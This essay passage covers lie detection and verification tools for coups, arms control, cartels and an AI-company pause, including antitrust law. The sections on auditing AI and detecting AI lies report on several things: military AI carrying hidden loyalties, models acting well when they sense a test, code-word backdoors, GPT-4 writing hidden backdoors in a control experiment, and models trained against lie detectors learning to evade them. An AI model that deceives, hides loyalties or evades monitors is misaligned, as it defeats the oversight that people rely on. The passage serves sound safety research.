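The reply about dictatorships is more convincing for popular revolts than for coups. *Lie detection is best when it's cheap to cooperate* argues that China's government, for example, already has elaborate ways to win over potential opponents, monitor the public and use force. Asking soldiers whether they would fire on a crowd might also reveal little, because a sincere answer to a hypothetical question is a poor guide to behaviour under extreme pressure. But asking senior officials each month whether they are planning anything could well prevent coups.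 The essay notes that coups rarely lead to democracy, yet they are the main way an established dictatorship changes direction.

Testing candidates is a good idea only if they can't easily avoid it. In a close election, an honest candidate might volunteer for a test and pressure the others to follow. But leaders could claim that a test would expose state secrets, or tell supporters the machine was unreliable. If few voters changed their minds as a result, leaders would lose almost nothing by refusing.

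| Person tested | Who wants the test | Can the person refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| General in a dictatorship | The ruler | Not without losing the job, or worse |
| Possible plotter | Other plotters | Yes, and may report the request |
| Dictator | Allies | Yes, unless they can threaten a rebellion |
| Candidate for office | Voters | Yes, but perhaps at the cost of some votes |

In-person tests therefore mostly favour people who already have power. *Lie detection is best when it's cheap to cooperate* suggests that software which works on ordinary speech or writing would be fairer, because the public could use it on interviews and debates without the speaker's consent. It could even check old recordings of leaders who no longer give interviews. But a ruler could use the same software on every general's phone calls, and a dictator can punish a lie more harshly than voters can, for example by having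 a general shot rather than voting a minister out.

The American constitution, which a reader of Decker's essay cited as a protection against forced tests, doesn't stop the government from making a test a condition of employment, and the government already uses polygraphs to screen some of its staff. American law bars most private employers from using lie detectors but lets the government test employees of defence contractors. The 2026 essay warns that this exception could extend to the leading AI companies, where the tests might expose foreign spies but could also help remove whistleblowers. Decker worries that a president could screen officials for personal loyalty instead of loyalty to the constitution, and that the main safeguard so far has been that the tests are unreliable.

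### Coups that need fewer people

All these effects assume that rulers and plotters need other people. Davidson argues in the AXRP interview that AI could change this. Military coups are very rare in mature democracies, and the greater danger there is an executive coup, in which an elected leader gradually removes the limits on his power, as in Davidson's example of Venezuela. Such a leader needs officials, judges and soldiers to cooperate, so he has to justify each step to them. AI systems could do much of their work without objecting.

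In the ten-commander example, an organiser who needs five human recruits has a 59% chance of avoiding an informer. If automated units replaced two of the recruits, the chance would rise to 73%, enough for the organiser to go ahead. If they replaced all five, nobody would be left to inform, and verifying people's loyalty would matter much less to both plotters and those trying to stop them.

Coup leaders also need some cooperation after they take power. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied with how it ran the country. Sufficiently capable AI might let a government replace the people who refused to work for it. This would require automating much more than the armed forces, because robot soldiers still need fuel, repairs and spare parts. A leader could still depend on human engineers long after he stopped needing human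 soldiers.

Davidson suggests that a coup could succeed if only 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to its leader and the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. This resembles a coup by a minority of an army, except that the leader doesn't have to mislead the majority about who is winning.

### Auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties

One proposed safeguard is to audit AI systems for hidden loyalties before giving them important roles. In some ways this should be easier than testing a general's loyalty. Carl Shulman, a researcher interviewed by 80,000 Hours, points out that AI could be more transparent than people, so different groups could each verify how a system works. Auditors can also run the same system through thousands of simulated crises, including ones in which a leader gives an illegal order.

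But a system with a hidden loyalty may behave well whenever it detects signs of a test. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that evaluations can't be trusted to show a model's real dispositions unless researchers can reliably detect deception. It presents methods that examine a model's internal workings as more promising than those that look only at its behaviour. Auditors would also have to confirm that the armed forces were using the model they had examined, since someone could replace it after the audit.

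Honesty tests on people could support these audits. Someone probably has to install a secret loyalty, so auditors could ask the engineers and executives whether they had installed one or knew of anyone who had. A small group could hide the installation from most of its colleagues, just as a few managers can hide a plan to cheat on a cartel.

The person with the most to gain from a disloyal system may also be able to block the audit. A head of state could refuse to let outsiders examine military AI because they might learn its weaknesses, and that concern would often be genuine. An audit for hidden loyalties would also find nothing wrong with a system that openly obeyed one person. Davidson notes that under current law it might be legal to program military robots to follow the head of state's instructions. Preventing that would require a rule about whom the robots must obey, and a way to enforce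 it against the person who commands them.

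## AI tools that verify claims without exposing secrets

Confidential verification aims to test a claim through a method or intermediary that reveals the answer but not the underlying data. A head of state who keeps auditors away from military AI because they might learn its weaknesses would lose that excuse if they could learn only whether the system had a hidden loyalty. Confidential verification could also ease the fear of espionage that Coe and Vaynman blame for the rarity of arms control. Physicists have tested a simple version for nuclear warheads, and AI systems might extend it to claims that physical instruments can't check.

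### Inspecting a warhead without seeing inside it

A treaty that covered warheads in storage would need a way to confirm that the object in a sealed container was a real warhead without revealing its secret design. Engineers have tried information barriers, which are machines that measure the object but show only a green or red light. The machine still holds the secret measurements, so the host country may fear that inspectors will extract them. The inspectors may also fear that the host has rigged the light.

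*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a method that never measures the secret. The method adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

An earlier paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that they match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts the marbles in each. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't tell what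 that number was. If Alice rigs one pair, there is only a 10% chance that Bob leaves it unchecked.

For warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles. A beam of them passes through the object, and those that get through form bubbles in a row of detectors. On its own, the pattern of bubbles would reveal the design, much like an X-ray. The inspection hides it as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a total, say 1,200 bubbles, which is what each detector would show if nothing stood in the way.
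2. The host privately preloads each detector with the number of bubbles that a genuine warhead would block. Where a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons for 400 bubbles, the host preloads 800.
3. The inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors to use on a trusted reference warhead and which to use on the object being tested.
4. The host exposes both objects to the beam, and the inspector counts the bubbles. If both are genuine, every detector shows about 1,200. The inspector could have predicted this, so it reveals nothing about the design.

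A host with a fake warhead could preload one set of detectors to match it. But in each round, the inspector has a 50% chance of using that set on the reference warhead, which would make the counts wrong. Five rounds would expose the fake with a probability of over 95% (Glaser and Goldston, 2015, *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*). Cheating also puts the host's secret at risk, because a mismatch leaves a pattern that the inspector can see.

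An honest mistake, such as a badly placed detector, could leak information in the same way. Glaser and Goldston suggest photographing the detectors without developing the film. The host then checks the detectors privately and releases them only if they contain no pattern. The inspector can compare the released detectors with the photographs to check that the host didn't alter them.

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method on steel and aluminium cubes under a hood. When the arrangement of cubes matched the reference, the counts varied randomly around the agreed total. The test clearly exposed three of four fakes, including one with a single steel cube missing. The evidence against the fourth, which had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was weaker because a genuine object would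 produce a similar result about 1.3% of the time.

The method proves only that objects match. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) point out in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* that the objects could all match an empty container. Inspectors therefore need another reason to believe the reference warhead is real. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes an unannounced visit to a missile base, where inspectors would take a deployed weapon at random as the reference, since a country is unlikely to arm its own missiles with fakes. The test also can't find warheads the host has hidden elsewhere.

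### An auditor that deletes what it reads

Many claims are too complicated to test by counting bubbles. Checking whether a company's research complied with a treaty, for example, might require interpreting thousands of documents. The AI auditor that Forethought proposes could do this. It would answer questions that organisations A and B had agreed on, and ask A for anything important that seemed to be missing. It would then send both sides a report covering its conclusions, how good its access was and whether it had found attempts to mislead it, before deleting A's data.

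Answers that each reveal little can together expose a secret, so the parties have to choose the questions carefully and limit what the answers reveal in total. Suppose A sold between 0 and 1,000 units last month and wants to keep the figure secret. Telling B whether A exceeded its quota reveals little, but if B could ask ten yes-or-no questions of its choice, it could find the exact figure by halving the range each time. Daley warns that a series of harmless-looking reports on computer use could show how often an AI laboratory runs experiments.

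Both sides also have to trust the model. A could plant text in its own files to manipulate the model, or the model's developer could have built in a secret loyalty. Carl Shulman explains in the 80,000 Hours interview that a model can behave normally until it encounters a code word and then act against its user. He compares this to commercial software, in which even Russian or Chinese security agencies can't reliably find every hidden flaw.

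The hardware has to run only the agreed model, without keeping or transmitting any data. Otherwise, the parties have only a promise that their data will be deleted. Forethought hopes that the parties could eventually verify what the hardware does themselves rather than rely on whoever owns the computers.

As in any audit, missing data is the hardest problem to rule out. An AI auditor could check far more records than the citric acid cartel's Swiss auditors could, and might notice a delivery without an invoice. But a dishonest company could also use AI to forge consistent records. Forethought suggests that developers start by building a system that tries to tell real datasets from counterfeit ones.

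Forethought thinks the most useful versions of these tools would be hard to build, because they would have to be extremely reliable. A company might use early versions, for example, to prove to investors that it is viable without showing them its detailed accounts.

### How close the technology is

In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues published *Verification for International AI Governance*, which estimates how well states could verify various agreements about AI.

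| Agreement | Verifiable today? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
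| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The estimates for data centres depend on a method that resembles the warhead inspection. While a state trains an AI system, its hardware produces cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters computed from the code and data. The strings reveal nothing about the code or data, but changing either would change the strings. The state later brings the code and data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard. Computers there confirm that the code and data match the commitments, run the other side's tests, and release only the results.

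Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the fingerprints. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some leading AI chips that lets outsiders confirm which program ran without seeing the data. The other adds verification devices to the data centre's network to record fingerprints of all traffic. These devices might take only months to develop and deploy, because they can use older, simpler chips that the two sides could make together. New features on the AI chips themselves would take years to spread, and nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

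These estimates allow for some unfavourable conditions, such as developers spreading training across many small data centres and algorithms improving rapidly. But the neutral data centre is still a proposal, and the cost of equipping networks on a large scale is unknown. The estimates in the five-year column also depend on a political effort that no government has yet promised.

Some of the technology already works. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected one another's code, then ran it on private data from several organisations without revealing that data. Keeping the data private protected the testers as well as the company, because a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information, and a developer that knew the exact questions could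 train its model to pass them.

Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial AI models, but would not rely on it against a determined attack by the United States or China. Daley reports that recent work on minimal disclosure reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but the work did not show that a whole treaty system could withstand a hostile state.

Daley also describes how progress could make agreement harder. If AI can infer more from the same reports, a state has reason to share less. Its rival is then less certain that the state is complying and demands more access, which increases the fear of spying. Even if computing power is measured perfectly, better algorithms may let a state build a dangerous system while staying within the limit.

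### When each side builds its own AI

Rivals may not need a neutral auditor if each side can build an auditor it trusts. Shulman suggests that they could separately develop honest AI advisers and compare the answers. A government might train a model on information up to a certain date, then test its forecasts of later events. It could also examine the model's internal workings to find what the model represents as true. Or it could train a model to deceive, then look for rules of reasoning and evidence under which deception fails but honest answers pass.

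If rivals do this independently and get the same answer, each has a reason to believe it. Shulman compares them to scientists of different religions, who agree about when the dinosaurs lived even though their religions' creation stories conflict.

An AI adviser could help where a lie detector would not. In 1904 Russian leaders sincerely expected to beat Japan, so a test of their honesty wouldn't have prevented the war. An AI adviser they had built themselves might have persuaded them that their chances were worse, but it would have lacked Japan's secret intelligence. Two advisers could also agree because they had learned the same mistake from similar data.

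Shulman expects the method to be fairly easy once the technology is mature and its principles are in textbooks. It is harder earlier, when one country is far ahead. The country behind can't build a comparable adviser, and the leading country may refuse to hand over its model because its lead gives it bargaining power. Sharing the code and training records would help but might not expose every deliberate flaw, since people have slipped such flaws into open-source software that anyone could inspect.

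The weaker side might still learn something from a stronger model it doesn't trust. Checking an argument is often easier than finding one, so the weaker side could use its own model to cross-examine the stronger one and demand evidence. In an early test of a related idea, Redwood Research had GPT-4 write programs containing hidden backdoors, then tried procedures for keeping them out. Shulman describes the results as progress, but the procedures didn't work perfectly.

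### Detecting lies by AI models

All these proposals would benefit from a lie detector for AI. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) describes one that reads a model's internal activity as it answers. On the paper's test conversations, it could catch about 91% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers, making it far more accurate than the National Research Council's hypothetical polygraph.

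Cundy and Gleave then used detectors like this to help train models, and found that some of the models learned to evade them. In the training conversations, a model could lie about something it had been told, such as a fault in an app. They gave 2 points to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie, to imitate human raters who like a pleasing lie unless someone points it out. A lie detected with probability q scores 2 − 3q on average, so honesty should score higher once the detector catches more than a third of lies.

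When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, models that learned by trial and error lied in over 85% of their answers. They had found ways of lying that the detector usually missed, so its success rate on other lies no longer applied. Detectors that caught over 90% of lies produced mostly honest models. Models also stayed honest if the training could not change them much. Models that learned only from fixed examples lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors.

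The same problem could affect the two-firm example, which assumes a fixed detection rate. An executive who could practise privately against a rival's detector might learn which lies it misses.

Even the 91% figure may not hold for the lies that matter most. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a model creates a false belief to achieve a goal. They argue that researchers don't have enough clear examples of such deception to measure how well a detector catches it.

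A model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be showing a reflex, like an opossum playing dead. Other models may be acting. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer but surrounded it with descriptions of its posture and voice, as if it were writing fiction. A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told that it was a different company's model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise, so its false statements about its identity may have been sincere.

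These doubts also apply to MASK's finding that larger models were no more honest than smaller ones, since some apparent lies may have been role-play. Researchers can identify some real deception by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But a detector tested only on such cases might miss a model that deceives without writing down its plan, and more capable models may be better at deceiving this way.

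### Honest AI, dishonest owner

A perfect lie detector for AI models would not test the people who own them. Suppose firm B questions firm A's pricing agent, which honestly answers that it will keep the price high. A's managers may already plan to change the agent's instructions tomorrow. If they have kept that plan out of its files, the agent would be sincere but wrong, as Adlai Stevenson was when he repeated a false story about the air raid on Cuba.

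Owners may also lie to an honest AI system. Forethought notes that even with a neutral AI mediator, a party will sometimes benefit from misrepresenting its position. The mediator could then honestly pass on a false claim.

An AI system's honest account of what it will do is good evidence of a firm's future conduct only if the firm can't override or replace the system. The account is then a verified commitment. Even if the firm can override or replace the system, an audit can reveal something about the owner's plans when AI agents do much of the work, because a firm that wanted to cheat would have to instruct the agents and risk leaving a record, find a way to instruct them without leaving one, or go back to using people.

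### Protection from spies and from investigators

Confidential verification protects a treaty member's secrets from its rivals, but it could also protect a cartel's secrets from investigators. Investigators have often relied on the records and witnesses that ordinary monitoring creates, such as Ajinomoto's internal memo, Louis Placé's notes on the Sugar Institute and the staff of AC-Treuhand. If an AI auditor reported only whether members had complied and then deleted their invoices, investigators would have no shared figures to find and no consultant to question.

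A digital zero-knowledge proof could leave even less evidence. Marleau and colleagues explain that it convinces only the person who takes part, because the participants could have invented the record of their exchange. They see this as a drawback for arms control, since other countries may want to know that the host and the inspector aren't faking the result together. It would be an advantage for a cartel, because a member that turned informer could still testify but couldn't use the proof it had received from another firm to support its testimony.

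Cartels may also have adequate tools before treaty signatories do. If Harack is right that confidential computing can protect commercial models but perhaps not state secrets, it could already be secure enough for firms that want to compare prices, while governments would still need tools that can withstand attacks by a great power.

Cartels would still leave some traces. Their members would have to agree on what the auditor should ask, and a list of questions about whether each firm had kept its price above $18 would be hard to explain. Investigators could still screen prices and bids for suspicious patterns, at least where they can get the data.

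Forethought's proposal for AI matchmakers, which would introduce people who could benefit from working together, raises a similar dilemma. If too many people can see the matchmakers' data, governments and companies can use it for surveillance, but if nobody can see it, criminals can use the service to find one another. Forethought suggests filtering who sees which data, but says it isn't sure how best to solve the problem.

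## Telling a treaty from a cartel, and the case of a pause among AI companies

Reserving verification tools for good uses would require telling treaties from cartels. The members' honesty is a poor guide, because honest people can agree to exploit everyone else. Honesty also does little to hold a coalition together when an outsider can make its members a better offer.

### Dividing 300 by majority vote

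Suppose A, B and C divide 300 by majority vote, so any two of them can take it all.

| Proposal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A and B exclude C | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| C tempts A away | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| B tempts C away | 0 | 100 | 200 |

Each new proposal passes because it gives two players more than the one before. No division is safe, because a safe one would have to give every pair 300 between them, or 900 across the three pairs. That 900 counts each player twice, so the players would need 450 in total, and there is only 300.

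Now suppose A and B promise each other 150, and a perfect lie detector confirms that both are sincere. C then offers A 200, and the lie detector can confirm that C is sincere too. A meant the promise to B but now has a better offer. Verifying intentions therefore helps C as much as it helps B. Better evidence of past conduct wouldn't help B, since nobody has hidden anything.

A verified commitment would end the bargaining. If A and B each adopt an unchangeable rule to vote for a 150-150 split, provided the other has adopted it too, C can't win either of them over with a better offer. But commitments protect whichever coalition forms first. All three players could commit to equal shares of 100, yet any two would get 150 each by committing to each other sooner.

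Repetition can partly replace commitment. Suppose the players divide a new 300 every year, and A expects that if it betrays B for a single payment of 200, B and C will permanently exclude it. A then stays loyal if δ is at least 1/4. But A could later try to break up B and C by making one of them an offer, so the threat of permanent exclusion is fairly weak.

### Cooperation at other people's expense

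Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, argues in *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020) that not every step towards more cooperation is an improvement, even though everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated. When sellers fix prices or a lobbyist bribes a politician, a small group cooperates successfully against a larger one. The essay also uses the majority game to suggest why politics may never reach a final, stable arrangement.

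Vote-buying shows how cheap this can be. Suppose a policy would cost each of 1,000 citizens $100, and each vote has a 1% chance of deciding whether it passes. A citizen who sells a vote for $2 loses only $1 on average from the higher chance that the policy passes, and so comes out ahead. Someone could therefore buy a majority for about $1,000 and pass a policy that costs the citizens $100,000 in total.

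The secret ballot discourages vote buying because voters can't prove how they voted, so a buyer doesn't know whether they kept their side of the deal. A reliable lie detector would remove that protection, because the buyer could ask them how they voted and tell whether they were lying.

Buterin also points out that observers often can't identify collusion from conduct alone. Suppose independent sellers would charge between $5 and $10, depending on their costs, while colluding sellers would charge between $8 and $13. A price of $8.75 fits both cases. Likewise, an AI company that delays a new model could be acting carefully on its own or keeping a promise to its rivals.

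Harmful agreements are hard to form partly because a member might refuse to take part and expose the others. Companies that run a blockchain can quickly agree on a routine technical change, but would find it much harder to organise an attack on their own users. Few people inform on a plan they approve of, so this risk mostly affects harmful plans. If members could verify one another's loyalty, it would probably help harmful plans most.

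### Forethought's case for building the tools

Forethought proposes that developers prioritise "defense-favoured" coordination tools, which seem likely to protect society more than they help people who want to abuse them. It worries about price-fixing, coups, AI companies colluding against everyone else, and people becoming more selfish if automated deals replaced social ties. But it also wants AI companies to be able to cooperate, because it expects competition to push them to race ahead dangerously unless coordination improves.

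Forethought argues that the tools could have large benefits, that somebody will probably build them anyway, and that some of them are hard to misuse. Examples of tools that are hard to misuse include software that helps a group hold an open discussion, and widely available tools for finding weaknesses in an organisation's rules. The last argument is convincing for those tools, but it doesn't apply to confidential verification, which a cartel would want most.

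If coordination tools are inevitable, that is a better reason to influence their design than to speed up their development. Forethought expects businesses to adopt the tools faster than diplomats will, so speeding up development could help cartels before it helps treaties, unless governments or charities funded the public uses first. Forethought calls the balance of harms and benefits an open question.

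### A test for harm to outsiders

Two questions separate most useful agreements from harmful ones:

- Do the members gain by avoiding waste, or by taking something from outsiders?
- Can outsiders see the terms?

One good test of where the gains come from is whether the members could fully compensate outsiders and still be better off. In Harrington and Skrzypacz's example, a cartel raised its price from $12 to $18 on 100 units a month. The two firms together gained $600 a month, exactly what their customers lost, so compensating the customers would have used up the whole gain. Two states that stop building missiles save money without taking it from anyone, except perhaps the missile makers.

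| Agreement | Source of the members' gain | Can outsiders see the terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret price-fixing | Customers | No |
| Advertised promises to match prices | Customers, if prices stay high | Yes, but they may misunderstand the effect |
| INF Treaty on missiles | Lower spending and less danger | Yes |
| Plot to seize power | The old ruler, and often citizens | No |

Making an agreement visible is useful because outsiders usually know best how it harms them. Visibility doesn't prove good intentions, though, as price-matching shows. Secret terms don't always harm outsiders, either. The deal that ended the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962 included a secret American promise to remove missiles from Turkey, and most of the world was better off for the deal.

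### Why a pause is a hard case

In a pause, AI companies would agree to stop developing more capable models for a time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the game in the two-firm example. A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals and does little to reduce the danger. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways to slow down if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

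Such a pause would produce both kinds of gain. It could prevent a disaster that would harm the companies and everyone else. It would also make customers wait longer for better products, while the companies spent less on research and kept collecting subscriptions.

Suppose a pause costs users $20 billion in lost benefits. If it reduces the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point, it prevents $100 billion of damage on average and is well worth it. If it reduces the chance by a tenth of a point, it prevents only $10 billion. Verification could show that every company had stopped, but not which estimate was right.

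The companies' safety motives are also hard to separate from their commercial ones. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a sensible way to persuade other chief executives, but it would also appeal to a cartel. Companies could make their safety motives more credible by freezing their prices during a pause or spending the money they saved on safety research.

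New competitors make it harder to tell a pause from a cartel. They protect customers from a price-fixing cartel, but a newcomer that ignored a pause could bring back the danger the pause was meant to prevent. An effective pause therefore has to restrain newcomers, which a cartel would also like to do.

### American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. American courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn some kinds, including price-fixing and limits on output, without considering any justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a court could treat a pause as a limit on output.

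Safety might not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient towards AI companies because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a company would have to risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss to find out.

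Alaga and Schuett proposed a more limited scheme in 2023, in which companies would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, which would pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on what makes the companies pause.

| What makes a company pause | Risk under American law |
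|---|---|
| Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| A separate contract with an auditor that all the companies use | Moderate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| A promise to its competitors | High |
| A law that requires it | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Felstead notes that the features that would make the promise to competitors work, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an agreement between the companies and of its terms. Verifiable honesty would therefore make a pause easier to sustain and easier to prosecute.

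Companies can sometimes act in parallel without breaking the law. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". If each AI company published reliable evidence of how fast it was advancing and then decided alone whether to slow down, the companies could end up with something like a pause without agreeing to one. This pause would be fragile, since any company could speed up again without breaking a promise.

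### What competitors may tell each other

Existing antitrust exemptions offer limited help for a pause among AI companies. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes a law that guarantees courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but the law excludes agreements that restrict output. Another law protects companies that share information about cyber threats. It could cover some safety research, but it wasn't written for AI and doesn't clearly protect a pause.

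American agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked for advice on new ones. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) recommended a safe harbour for collaborations whose participants together hold up to 20% of the market, or 25% for research. The leading AI companies together would almost certainly exceed both limits. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for safe harbours specifically for AI safety and cybersecurity.

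ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) proposes that agencies presume an information exchange lawful if the information is routine, old enough and combined so that nobody can identify individual companies. Verifying a pause would require nearly the opposite, because each company would want current evidence about what a particular rival was developing, which is among that rival's most valuable secrets. Confidential verification could narrow the exchange to a statement that each company had complied, but the companies would still have to agree on what compliance meant.

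Lawyers disagree about how much current antitrust law obstructs joint safety work. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason for not working together more. ProMarket argues that an existing security alliance among large companies could itself break the Sherman Act. But the lawyer Evan Miller says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A company may also use legal risk as an excuse for refusing to cooperate.

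### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including agreements to fix prices or to limit production or technical development. Competitors can also break it by exchanging sensitive plans, even if they never promise each other anything. But the article allows a restrictive agreement if it improves production or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place.

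Two cases show how these rules might apply to a pause. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission approved an agreement by washing machine makers to stop producing and importing their least energy-efficient models. The agreement restricted output, but the Commission estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers.

In 2021, by contrast, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. The washing machine agreement removed the worst products, while the carmakers held back better ones. A pause could resemble either agreement, because the models it held back would be more capable but perhaps also more dangerous.

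European law may therefore leave a little more room for a safety argument than American law, but the companies would have to prove that they met all four conditions. They would have to show that customers shared in the benefit, which would be easier if the danger threatened everyone.

In a 2021 article on antitrust and AI, Hua and Belfield argued that competition law can conflict with cooperation between AI developers, but that careful design can reconcile the two. For example, OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that is close to building AI as capable as people. Felstead points out that a company could decide on its own to stop competing, but that helping a competitor would probably require the competitor's consent, and so an agreement.

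### From a conditional offer to a lawsuit

In mid-2026 the Anthropic Institute said it expected Anthropic would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Even if every company makes this offer, they could all keep racing while each waits for the others, so somebody has to arrange when the pause begins.

In his September essay, Amodei proposed slowing progress, which he distinguished from halting development. Independent evaluators would first work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then coordinate their pace, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators. Amodei also wrote that the government would need to grant a "narrow waiver" for some safety discussions, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal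 agreement*.

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly responded in favour the day the essay appeared. Two days later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company wouldn't wait for an exemption. An OpenAI executive then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs' case relies almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' replies as acceptance, and they cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

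The plaintiffs object to an alleged agreement among the companies to slow down. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are false. A court would have to decide whether there was an agreement or whether the executives had only expressed similar opinions. The case also shows that openness can add legal risk, since companies that had made the same plans in private would have given the plaintiffs much less to quote.

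### The search for an exemption

Officials were hostile to the idea of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that request both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was speaking personally, and argued that the regulations would protect established companies from newcomers. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

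Others doubted the companies' sincerity. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked Congress and regulators for broad protection. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. A lie detector would be of limited help here, because an executive could sincerely want a safer industry and also expect to profit from slower competition.

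Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that reduce competition. Another objected that if safety could excuse a loss of competition, companies would soon offer other social goals as excuses. A third preferred direct regulation of AI to any agreement among developers.

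On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Supreme Court ruled in a 1940 case against oil companies that informal approval from officials doesn't protect companies from the Sherman Act, so the accord would offer little legal protection for a pause.

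In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. He rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland replied that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international deal.

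This disagreement affects which agreement would count as a treaty. If a year or two of extra safety work is enough, a short slowdown among American companies could prevent a great deal of harm. If it isn't, the slowdown would restrict competition at home without removing the danger, and only an agreement between states would pass the test.

### Public terms

Publishing the terms of a pause would let customers, smaller developers and independent researchers object to them. For example, these groups could see whether an agreement about dangerous cyber capabilities also delayed ordinary office software.

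The Danish concrete market shows the danger of publishing too much. If companies announced detailed plans for each model, they would learn when their rivals expected to release a competing product and could delay their own. It would be safer to publish the rules and whether each company had complied, while keeping research schedules private. Outsiders would then have to trust whoever checked compliance.

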